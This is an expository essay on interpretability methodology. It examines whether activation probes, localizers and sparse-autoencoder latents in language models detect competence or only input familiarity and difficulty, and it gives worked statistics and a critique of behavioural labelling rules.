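# Do Neuron-Activation Probes Measure What a Model Can Do, or How Familiar Its Inputs Are?

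## What activation probes measure, and what would count as competence

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. A unit is one of those numbers, and its activation is its value on a given input. An activation probe is any procedure that infers something about a network from its activations on chosen inputs. Researchers use probes on language models to locate grammar or factual knowledge, to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, and to argue about what a model can do.

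*Do I Know This Entity?*, by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), illustrates a problem with the last of these uses. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and they dropped the names in between. Then they looked for internal signals that were active on one group but not the other. One was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

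The signal fires on names that the model tends to answer questions about correctly. It may be part of the machinery that recalls the facts, or it may register only that the name appeared often in the training text, in which case it would fire just the same if the model could recall nothing about the name. We can't tell which from the gap between the two groups, because the names a model has facts about are mostly names it saw often in training, so both explanations predict the same gap. Testing more names of the same sort would not help. Ferrando and colleagues also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, and the "known" signals fired less on them. Both explanations fit this result too, since the songs were new to the models and the models had no facts about them.

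A confound is a property that varies with the one under study and could produce the same result. Familiarity is the confound here, and separating it from ability requires familiar names the model fails on and unfamiliar items it gets right.

### Units, layers and the residual stream

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these lists. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called the MLP, which transforms each token's list on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step roughly as

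h(after) = h(before) + attention output + MLP output

The running list h is the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added since. Traces of the input's exact words can therefore persist deep into the network, where a probe may pick them up.

A unit can be a neuron, which is a value inside the MLP, or one coordinate of a layer's output. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) counts 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates in LLaMA-3-8B, or 131,072 units. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that is more active on correct answers may therefore be active for one reason on geography questions and for a different reason on sports questions.

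Every unit has a separate activation at every token, so researchers must also choose which token to probe. Ferrando and colleagues read the last token of the name, while others read the token right after the model's answer. Because these models process text from left to right, an activation after the answer can reflect the answer's wording, but one at the end of a name cannot be affected by later words.

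### Three forms of probe

The simplest probe compares averages. Run the model on two sets of inputs, record one unit's activation on each input, and compute the t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here m is the mean activation in a set, s the standard deviation and n the number of inputs. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on 200 questions the model gets right and 1.4 on 200 it gets wrong, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both sets. The gap between the means is 0.6, the denominator is 0.15, and t is 4. With 50 questions in each set, the same gap gives a t of 2. A large t therefore means the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap may still be small, and t does not show what caused it.

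A localizer runs this comparison on every unit and keeps those with the largest differences. The method comes from neuroscience, where comparing responses to faces and other objects identifies the brain regions that process faces. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and took the units with the highest t-values as the model's "language network". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones and kept the top 1% of units. They first took the absolute value of each activation, so a strongly negative activation counted as a strong response.

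A localizer that selects the top 1% of units in LLaMA-3-8B returns 1,310 units for any two sets of inputs, so finding units is not in itself a result. The direction of the contrast also matters. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) reports that correct answers activate far fewer neurons than incorrect ones, and a search for units that are more active on correct answers would miss any unit that contributes by becoming less active.

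A linear classifier reads many units at once. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on labeled inputs, then score the classifier on held-out inputs. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a typical example, a "correctness probe" at every layer of Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B that predicts from the residual stream whether the answer just given was right. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that such a score depends on the classifier and the probing dataset as well as the model. The classifier will use anything in the activations that correlates with the label.

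If the fitting procedure also penalises the size of the weights, most of them fall to zero, leaving only a few units. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to select fewer than one in a thousand neurons, whose activity predicts wrong answers to trivia questions. On Gemma-3-27B, the classifier judged 83.6% of answers correctly, against 65.2% for the same number of random neurons. It reached 95.9% on questions about things that do not exist, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". On Llama-3.1-8B, the same test gave 43.1%, below the result for random neurons. *H-Neurons* interprets the results as a sign that the neurons capture hallucination in general. That may be right, but neurons that respond to novelty could also do well on questions about invented names, because such names are about as unfamiliar as names can be.

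Besides familiarity, the model's judgement of its own answers is another possible confound. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether the model, when asked, judges it correct. The two often agree, so a classifier trained on correctness labels may detect the model's judgement instead.

The third form of probe responds to the trouble with polysemantic neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. An encoder produces z from h, a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z, and training minimises

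‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The second punishes activity, with λ setting the balance, so only a few entries are active on any one input. Each entry is a latent, and with luck it stands for one recognisable concept. The "known" and "unknown" signals in Gemma were latents of this kind. Strictly, a latent is not one of the model's own numbers, but researchers handle it the way they handle a unit. Ferrando and colleagues scored those latents by how often they were active in each group, and for a chat model, Gemma 2B IT, they used the t-statistic between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, leaving out refusals. The best latent reached an AUROC of 0.73. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive item above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.)

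The same latent also activates on ordinary web text, in passages such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". This suggests that the latent represents a general notion of missing information rather than the ability to recall a fact.

### Competence, familiarity and difficulty

Competence is the ability to reliably give correct outputs on a class of tasks, including on items not in the training data. Cognitive scientists distinguish it from performance, which is behaviour on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the distinction with a student who passes only by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Similarly, a language model that cannot answer a test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, according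 to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They also require that success not be a coincidence, and their example is close to the problem with probes. Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. In one version, he has seen all these vases before, with their labels, and remembers them. In another, he is sorting them by condition, and the battered ones in this collection happen to be the fakes. In both versions, his score is little evidence of whether he can detect a forgery.

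Models take shortcuts like the one in the second story. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by whether they shared the same words. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) proposes a criterion that excludes such cases. Performance should depend on the properties that matter to the task and stay the same when other properties change.

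Familiarity is how well the training data cover an input, and its opposite is novelty. Kevin's remembered vases show familiarity without competence, as does a model that has memorised the answer to one much-repeated riddle but fails on every new riddle of the same kind. A model can also be competent on a novel input. The string "48,317 + 26,954" has probably never appeared in any training set, yet a model that can add will give 75,271. A name can also appear often in text that says almost nothing about the person. For example, a news photographer may be credited under thousands of pictures in the training data, yet the model may be unable to give her birthplace.

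Difficulty is how likely the model is to fail on an item. An item can be difficult because it is unfamiliar, takes many steps, or is worded ambiguously. Labels based on right and wrong answers therefore don't isolate competence, since a model can fail for reasons other than lacking it. For example, a unit whose activation tracks the number of steps in a problem would separate right answers from wrong ones quite well, even if it played no part in solving the problem.

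### The claims a probe may have to support

Much of the confusion over probes comes from using evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. Writing the claim down before collecting activations helps. There are four candidate claims about the "known" latent in Gemma, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the latent distinguishes the two sets of names. This requires only a score above chance on names that weren't used to choose the latent. Any difference between the sets can produce such a score, including the length of the names or the language they come from.

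A stronger claim is that a particular property, here the model's ability to recall facts about a name, can be read from the activations. To support this claim, the probe has to beat controls. One control is to retrain the same classifier on the same inputs with random labels. The drop in accuracy from the real labels to the random ones is the probe's selectivity, and a small drop suggests that the classifier is memorising. Another is a surface baseline, a classifier that sees only the text or the input embeddings. A simple classifier is also better evidence than a complicated one, which may compute the property from other information. But these controls don't rule out familiarity, because a probe for familiarity would easily pass the random-label control and could also beat the surface baseline. To show that the probe reads ability, a researcher has to show that the score holds up among items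 of equal familiarity. Low scores are hard to interpret too, and Barez and colleagues list it as a mistake to conclude from one that a property is absent.

The next claim is that the model uses the property. A probe can read information that no later layer uses, or, as the online notes *Probes and Validity* put it, a feature can arrive too late to affect behaviour. Evidence of use requires an intervention, in which researchers remove the information from the activations, or swap in the activations from another input, and check whether the output changes as predicted. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If the output does change, the model uses something at that spot, but it may still be using familiarity. A model could well rely on a signal that a name is familiar when it answers or declines a question, and altering that signal would change its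 answers without changing the facts it has stored.

The strongest claim is that these particular units carry the ability. To support it, ablating them (switching them off or replacing their values) has to damage the ability more than ablating the same number of random units. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) explains why this is not enough. Ablation can break a model in ways unrelated to what the units normally do, so the damage has to be selective and leave other abilities largely intact. Ablation can also harm performance when the researcher has found only some of the relevant units, so a claim to have located the ability also needs evidence of sufficiency, which means that the chosen components can support the behaviour without the rest. If the ability is competence in the sense above, both tests have to include unfamiliar items that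 the intact model gets right.

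## How unfamiliar and difficult inputs change activations by themselves

When a question gets harder or its wording less familiar, activations throughout a network can change. Activity may concentrate in a few units, or activations may shrink overall. A researcher who compares questions a model can answer with questions it can't will also pick up these general changes.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models' last hidden state is sparser on harder inputs, meaning that a small share of its coordinates holds more of the activity. This state is the residual stream after the final layer, read at the last token of the prompt. Jin and colleagues trace the effect to how familiar the input is.

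### Measuring concentration

Their main measure, Top-k Energy, is the share of the total squared activation that the largest k% of coordinates hold:

Top-k Energy = (sum of h² over the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of h² over all coordinates)

"Largest" here means largest in absolute value. For example, the states (3, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 0) have the same length, because the squares of their coordinates add up to 12 in both. The square of the largest coordinate makes up 9/12 of that total, or 75%, in the first state and 4/12, or 33%, in the second. The first state is therefore sparser on this measure, even though only the second contains a zero. Multiplying every coordinate by ten would leave both percentages unchanged, so Top-k Energy does not depend on overall size.

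Other measures of sparsity can disagree with Top-k Energy. Effective rank is roughly the fraction of coordinates that share the activity, so a lower value means a sparser state. It is 0.58 for the first state and 0.75 for the second, which agrees with Top-k Energy. Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the absolute values with the vector's length. That sum is 6 in both cases, so both states score 0.27. Jin and colleagues found the same trend on several of these measures in most of their tests, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one formula.

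Now suppose that a model's average state is (3, 1, 1, 1) on hard questions and (2, 2, 2, 0) on easy ones. The first and last coordinates are higher on the hard questions, and the middle two are higher on the easy ones. A localizer that contrasted hard with easy arithmetic would therefore find units whether it looked for higher activation on the hard questions or on the easy ones, even if none of those units did any arithmetic.

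### Four ways of making a task harder

Jin and colleagues worked mostly with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They began with MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems at five difficulty levels. On Qwen2.5-7B, sparsity rose with difficulty, with a correlation above 0.89 in absolute value on all three measures they used.

That figure describes a trend across five levels, and individual problems vary far more. DeepMath-103K gives each problem its own difficulty score, from about 1 to 10. The correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounts for under 2% of the variation in the first model and about 7% in the second. Jin and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the 7B model, but with the 10,000 problems they sampled, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce a p-value that small. The correlation also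 varied by layer, and at layer 8 of the 1.5B model it was −0.09, so harder problems gave slightly less concentrated states.

In the second manipulation, Jin and colleagues added wrong answers without changing the questions. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, offers ten options per question. They raised this to 15 and then 20 by adding altered copies of existing options, for example with the sign of a number flipped. On Qwen2.5-3B, average concentration rose at each step in nearly every subject.

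For the third, they paired questions with passages that contradict what the model learned in training. One passage defines an equation as showing the equality of 9 expressions. On Qwen2.5-3B, the contradictory passages raised Top-5% Energy by about 6 percentage points and Top-10% Energy by about 5, compared with truthful passages. Larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B, changed in the same direction.

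Finally, they kept a question fixed and lengthened the background text in front of it from 8,000 tokens to 64,000. The states in the middle layers barely changed, but those in the last layers became more concentrated as the text got longer.

All four manipulations make the task harder, but they also change the prompt in other ways. Extra options and background make it longer, and a question with twenty options is unusual in any training set. Contradictory passages contain statements that people seldom write.

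One of the smaller experiments suggests that oddness can matter more than difficulty. Jin and colleagues put different contexts before simple questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, and measured Top-5% Energy in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It averaged 57% after a true sentence about a related topic, 60% after a false sentence, and 76% after a single stray word such as "Promotion". The stray word had by far the largest effect, but it adds no reasoning step and makes the prompt shorter than a full sentence would, so neither difficulty nor length explains the result well.

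### What happens during training

To find out where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph. Its facts are strings such as "Q12 P5 Q31", which means that entity 12 has relation 5 to entity 31. Rules imply further facts. For example, if x has relation 1 to y, and y has relation 2 to z, then x has relation 3 to z. Given the first two items of a fact, the model has to predict the third. Because the researchers generated the graph, they knew exactly which facts the model had been trained on.

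They tested three groups of items, which they describe as memorised, in-distribution and out-of-distribution. After 2,500 training steps, their two largest models gave these results:

| Model | Measure | Memorised | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion parameters | Accuracy | 81% | 63% | 38% |
| | Top-5% Energy | 29.60% | 29.75% | 30.11% |
| 0.17 billion parameters | Accuracy | 81% | 58% | 37% |
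| | Top-5% Energy | 27.64% | 27.58% | 27.76% |

In the larger model, concentration rises as accuracy falls, but by only half a percentage point in total. The smaller model has nearly the same accuracies, but its concentration doesn't consistently rise or fall with accuracy. Accuracy can therefore drop by more than 40 points with hardly any change in concentration. Jin and colleagues take the difference between the models as a sign that the pattern appears only with enough capacity and training.

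They also followed the largest model over 5,000 steps on a fixed sample of its training items. Top-5% Energy started at about 27.5%, rose to nearly 32% around step 1,300, then fell back to about 27.8%. Accuracy rose from around 10% to above 60% in the early phase and settled near 75%. They interpret this as the model first picking out a few useful coordinates and later spreading what it has learned over many, which would leave activations more concentrated for unfamiliar material than for familiar material.

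This would explain why mastered inputs have less concentrated states. But Top-5% Energy is almost the same at the end of training as it was before training, when the model had learned nothing. A low value can occur with either mastery or complete ignorance, so comparisons only make sense within one model at one stage of training.

Jin and colleagues support their account with a proof that, in a simplified network, weight decay (a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters) first makes activations smaller, and errors on persistently hard examples later make them grow again. However, they trained their transformers without weight decay. The proof also concerns the average absolute activation, which falls when every coordinate shrinks by the same factor, while Top-k Energy stays the same. The mechanism in the proof could produce something like the observed curve, but a different one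 must have produced the curve in their experiment.

### Familiarity or difficulty?

In the synthetic graph, accuracy falls along with familiarity, so the averages cannot separate the two. Part of what looks like the third group's greater distance from the training data may also be ambiguity. The second and third groups both consist of implied facts that the model did not see in training, but facts in the second follow from rules of three or more steps, and those in the third from rules of one or two. The short rules turned out harder because several entities often fit the same query.

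The published averages from the same experiment combine right and wrong answers. Separating them could show whether concentration follows exposure to the data or success. If it follows exposure, it should be about equal for right and wrong answers within each group, whereas if it follows success, it should differ. Both groups allow this comparison, since the largest model got about 19% of the memorised items wrong and 38% of the out-of-distribution items right.

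It also wasn't obvious beforehand that unfamiliar inputs would give the more concentrated states. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of four Polish language models, tests the opposite intuition, that recalling a stored fact should activate a compact set of units while making one up should activate the network diffusely. The study also gives a reason to doubt this intuition: researchers can silence most of a language model's components on any given token with little effect, whether or not the model knows the answer.

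The measure can still help to sort problems, whether it tracks novelty or difficulty. Jin and colleagues used it to choose worked examples for the prompt, matching their concentration to that of the new problem. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, against 75.2% with the best competing method, a difference of seven problems.

### Smaller activations on unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs also tend to produce smaller activations, a change that Top-k Energy cannot detect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave image and text classifiers inputs less and less like their training data, such as handwritten digits rotated further and further. In the later layers, the signal that each layer passed on weakened as the inputs became less familiar.

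They argue that training fits a layer's weights to the directions in which training inputs usually vary. An unusual input lies partly outside those directions, so some of it is lost when the layer multiplies it by the weights. These losses build up across layers. If each layer passed on only 90% as much of the signal as it would for a familiar input, about 35% would be left after ten layers. The network's built-in constants then dominate the output, which drifts towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is how common each class was in training. Kang and colleagues found this drift across eight datasets, though inputs deliberately altered to fool the network can be an exception.

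Engineers had already used this effect to detect unfamiliar images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes a detector based on the length of activation vectors, but notes that meaningless patterns can also strongly activate a network's filters. Short vectors therefore suggest that an input is unfamiliar, though unfamiliar inputs can produce long ones too.

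In language models, activations appear to be larger for more famous subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examined how LLaMA-3-8B represents the subject of a factual question, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often the subject appears in the training text. Some wrong answers draw on real associations with the subject, and others have little to do with it. The subject's activation vectors were about as long before association-based mistakes as before correct answers, and shorter before the other mistakes. Correct answers and association-based mistakes were both rare for the least-viewed subjects (5% and 1%). A probe that relied on vector length would therefore group some mistakes about famous subjects with the correct answers.

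This affects any localizer that compares averages. If every activation is 20% smaller on unfamiliar inputs, a unit that averages 2.0 on familiar inputs will average 1.6 on unfamiliar ones, and the localizer may select it. Dividing each activation vector by its length removes that difference, but not differences in how concentrated the activations are. For example, (3, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 0) have the same length, so they still differ in concentration after the division.

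### Images outside the training classes

Novelty is easier to define for image classifiers because they have a fixed list of classes. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each concept, they took 100 images and averaged their activations just before the final classifier to make a template. They then measured how far each image's activations departed from its concept's template.

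Images of cats, dogs and cars stayed close to their templates. Images of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, and images taken through a microscope were much further from theirs. ImageNet has no class for either. The networks' guesses were also more scattered for these unfamiliar concepts. The five most common guesses covered only 37–63% of the images, compared with 89–99% for the familiar concepts.

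The samples are small, and rangoli designs may look less alike than cats do. Training on ImageNet also pushes a network to respond similarly to all cats, but doesn't push it to do so for rangoli. The comparison isn't strong evidence about ability either, because a network with no class for rangoli can't answer correctly.

In a second test, closer to the situation of someone building a probe, Ponde and colleagues made a template from photographs of Indian roads and found that Turkish roads departed from it more than other Indian roads did. But standing cats fitted a template of sleeping cats about as well as sleeping cats did. The road result shows that activations can shift within a single concept, with no evidence that the network handles one country's roads worse. The road photographs came from two separate collections, so differences in cameras and framing may have contributed to the shift.

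Researchers have also built detectors that look for unfamiliar activations neuron by neuron. A good example is the method that Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, developed for image classifiers. They first give each neuron a state, which combines its output with its influence on the network's prediction. Next they record how densely the training images fill each part of the neuron's range. The coverage score of a state is

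coverage = min(density, r) / r

where r is the density that counts as full coverage. With r set to 2, a state with a density of 0.5 scores 0.25, and any state with a density of 2 or more scores 1. The detector averages the scores over all neurons and flags an input as unfamiliar if the result is low.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.946. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average was 0.870, with scores ranging from 0.93 when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits to 0.73 when they were photographs of places. The method needs no information about whether the network classified anything correctly. A probe meant to measure competence could therefore reach an AUROC above 0.9 by detecting only novelty, if it was tested by comparing familiar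 with unfamiliar images.

Dietterich and Guyer proposed in 2022 that such detectors mainly respond to the absence of familiar features, rather than to anything new in the image. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports results consistent with this. A network trained on digits was worse at rejecting handwritten characters from other alphabets, which share many features with digits, than at rejecting visual noise. If this is right, a unit that activates less on unfamiliar inputs may be an ordinary detector of some common stroke or texture. Comparing average activations would make it look like a familiarity unit, even though it doesn't signal familiarity as such.

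### Structure that the network does not use

A probe can read information that no later layer uses, and some of it comes from the data. Activations are transformations of the inputs, so they carry regularities of the data even where the network doesn't use them. Some interpretability researchers therefore distinguish features of the activations, which describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which are the quantities that the network's computation relies on.

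A network's activations can show a pattern that comes from its inputs and that the network has not learned. Suppose a network has learned to add two numbers, x and y. Every pair in the data satisfies y = x², but the network has not learned this and treats the numbers as independent. A plot of its activations will still show the curve, and someone might wrongly conclude that the network represents the relationship between x and y. Testing it on the pair (3, 1), which lies off the curve, shows that it does not, because it still correctly answers 4 and would have done so whatever curve the data followed.

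Networks can also create unused structure of their own. For example, ten neurons might jointly approximate x², while the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations. Many changes to the ten activations don't change that sum, so they don't affect the output.

How often a name or phrase occurs in the training text is also a fact about the data. Activations can reflect this frequency without the network using that information, though in some cases networks do use it.

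### Neurons for frequency and uncertainty

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies "token-frequency neurons" in the final layer of small language models. These neurons raise or lower the score of every possible next token in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. This moves the model's prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible fallback when the context gives little help. In Pythia 410M, a model whose training text is public, predictions came closer to those frequencies as the model became less certain.

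Predicting rare tokens seems to depend on a small group of neurons. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, replaced the activation of each final-layer neuron in turn with its average and measured how much the prediction error changed. For rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons had a far larger influence than the rest. They found no such group for common tokens. Their measure counts changes in either direction, so it includes neurons that make rare tokens harder to predict. The finding suggests that an ablation could mislead, since switching off these neurons could lower the score on a chemistry test full of rare words and make them look like chemistry neurons.

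Stolfo and colleagues also studied entropy neurons, which control how confident a prediction is, mostly without changing which token is most likely. Just before a transformer scores the possible next tokens, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Entropy neurons write to the residual stream in directions that hardly affect the scores directly, but their output adds to its total size, so the rescaling shrinks everything else and brings the scores closer together. For example, if three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 87%. If the scores shrink to 2, 1 and 0, the first token is still the most likely, but its probability falls to 67%. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models up to LLaMA2 7B.

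One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small shows how badly a localizer could go wrong. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages so that the model could predict the second copy by looking back at the first. On the second copy, its predictions improved sharply and the neuron became more active. The entropy neurons changed more than any others in the final layer, so a localizer that compared well-predicted tokens with badly predicted ones in this text would probably rank them near the top. Yet when Stolfo and colleagues held this neuron at its earlier average activation, the model became much more confident, and the entropy of its predictions fell by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions and reduced the loss from confident mistakes.

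## Establishing item by item what the model can do

A probe for ability needs two groups of items, those the model can handle and those it can't. A researcher can sort the items in advance by guessing what such a model should know, or can test the model on every item and sort them by its answers. The second method gives each item a behavioural label.

Labels for what a model knows can be badly wrong if they are guessed in advance. For *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Grzegorz Brzezinka listed 42 famous Polish athletes, including the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and labelled them "known". He then asked four models who each athlete was, five times per athlete, and had another model grade the answers. The models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters answered correctly all five times for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes. The small models mostly identified the athlete but added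 false achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. Yet a linear classifier trained to separate the "known" names from invented ones scored an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every model, including the smallest, which could not reliably describe any of the athletes.

The counts also depend on the grading. A more lenient standard required the right person and sport but allowed omissions and answers cut off by the length limit. Under that standard, the same four models answered correctly about 6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes. The lenient grader seems to have made few outright mistakes, since Brzezinka checked 615 of its verdicts by hand and found two that looked wrong. So the researcher has to decide what counts as a correct answer before labelling anything, and label the items again for every model.

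### Invented names

Many researchers fill the "unknown" group with invented names. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) takes known names from Wikipedia and unknown ones from a collection of fictitious people, such as "Jaime Vasquez". The aim was to make a model forget a real person by pushing its activations for that person towards those for an unknown one. Invented names suit that purpose reasonably well, though Yamashita and colleagues concede that using them doesn't exactly reproduce a model trained without the person.

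They suit a competence probe much less, because every item in the "unable" group is then unfamiliar as well.

Invented names may also look different from real ones. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They could tell the two apart with 83% accuracy from the length of the name's input embedding, before any layer had processed it. For a harder test, they added fakes that sound plausible, such as "the Treaty of Valmora", and real places that sound made up, such as Vanuatu.

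Invented entities can also be familiar to a model. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates fictional entities, which probably appear in a model's training data, from synthetic ones built to resemble nothing in it. The training data may include thousands of pages about Sherlock Holmes, for example. An invented name can also belong to real people, as Jaime Vasquez surely does.

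A better approach is to record familiarity and ability separately for each item. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) describes a set of real Polish names in ten bands of popularity, plus invented names of similar length, and compares a familiarity signal in the activations with whether the model answered correctly. The signal and accuracy broadly rose together, but recording both lets a researcher find the exceptions, such as names that register as familiar but that the model gets wrong.

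### Three labelling rules

Three studies show how much behavioural labels can vary. Ferrando and colleagues labelled names by how many facts the model got right. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) labelled trivia, biomedical and web-search questions by repeated sampling, which can give different answers to the same question because the model picks its words at random according to its own probabilities. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) also used repeated sampling, on yes/no questions, to find facts that a model demonstrably knows, so that they could study what happens when it contradicts those facts while playing a role.

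| Study | Counted as able | Counted as unable | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | At least two facts about the name right | Every fact wrong | One fact right |
| Cavus and colleagues | Ten of ten answers right | None of ten right | One to nine right |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Five consistent answers that agree with the truth | No such group | Everything else |

The rule in the first row is more lenient for some kinds of name because the number of facts checked varies. Ferrando and colleagues checked three facts about each basketball player, four about each city or song, and six about each film. If a model has a 0.2 probability of guessing any one fact correctly, its chance of guessing at least two is 10% for a player, 18% for a city or song, and 34% for a film. Real guessing rates differ from fact to fact. A birth date is nearly impossible to guess, but a model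 whose training data never included the name Detmold might still guess that the town is in Germany.

The rule can also make the opposite error, calling a player unknown when the model knows him for a famous shot but doesn't know his birthplace, birth date or teams. Ferrando and colleagues accept both errors because they wanted a reasonable separation rather than perfect labels. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) suggests catching missed knowledge by asking one open question about the person and giving credit for any specific fact. The question includes a short description, such as "a professor of mathematics at MIT working on PDEs", to distinguish the person from others with the same name.

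Cavus and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Asking each question ten times doesn't correct a systematic fault in this check. If the reference answer is "John F. Kennedy" and the model always writes "JFK", it scores zero out of ten and the question goes into the "hallucinated" group. They also counted refusals as wrong, so that group can mix confident falsehoods with admissions of ignorance, which may produce quite different activations.

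Von Klinski and colleagues labelled questions under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", because a model told to play a flat-earther will give different answers. A behavioural label applies to a model under a particular prompt, so anyone who labels under one prompt and probes under another has to check that the labels still hold. They also discarded the questions that the assistant answered incorrectly, which leaves only one of the two groups that a competence probe needs.

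### Guessing and fixed biases

A model that picks at random on a two-option question has a 1/2 chance of being right once. If its guesses are independent, its chance of being right every time is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 with five samples and (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024 with ten. Out of 1,000 such questions, a test that requires every sample to be correct would wrongly count about 500 as known with one sample, 31 with five, and one with ten.

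But a model that doesn't know the answer may always say "yes" instead of guessing at random. It will then score ten out of ten on every question whose answer is yes and zero on the rest. The labels will look clean, but they will only record which questions have "yes" as the answer. A weaker bias can also produce many wrong labels. A model that says "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the question, has a 59% chance of getting all five samples right on a question whose answer is yes, and a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

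Balancing yes and no answers helps reveal such a bias. Of the 1,486 questions that von Klinski and colleagues kept, 707 have the answer yes and 779 no, so a model that always said "no" would be right on only 52%. But it would still pass all 779 questions whose answer is no, so balance doesn't correct the individual labels. Some subsets are less balanced. Of the 100 questions for a medieval physician, 65 have the answer no.

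Biases can also depend on the order of the options. *GKnow* (2026) gives an example in which Olmo-8b was asked what gender doctors usually are. Its most probable answer changed when "men or women" in the question was changed to "women or men".

If the researcher asks each question with its two options in both orders, a model that always picks the first option will fail half the samples. Five samples in each order take as much compute as ten in one order, and a random guesser still has only a 1/1024 chance of passing all ten. For yes/no questions, the researcher can reword the question so that the right answer flips. For example, a model that always answers "yes" will get either "Is 91 a prime number?" or "Is 91 a composite number?" wrong.

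Neither remedy detects a preference for particular content. A model that always picks the more famous of two cities will correctly choose Paris over Lyon as the capital of France, however the options are ordered or the question is worded. It will answer wrongly only when the less famous city is the capital, as when it has to choose between Sydney and Canberra for Australia. This bias is a particular problem here because it lets familiarity produce the right answers, so the question set has to include cases where the familiar option is wrong.

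### Separate items for selecting and testing

Once the items are labeled, the researcher has to hold some out for testing. A localizer will select units for any two sets of inputs, and those units will appear to distinguish the two sets on the items used to select them.

Brzezinka measured how large this effect can be by shuffling the labels at random, picking the layer that best separated the two meaningless groups, and repeating this many times. In one shuffle out of twenty, the best layer's AUROC reached or exceeded a threshold of roughly 0.70 to 0.74. An AUROC of 0.70 would therefore be weak evidence if the same items had been used to choose the layer.

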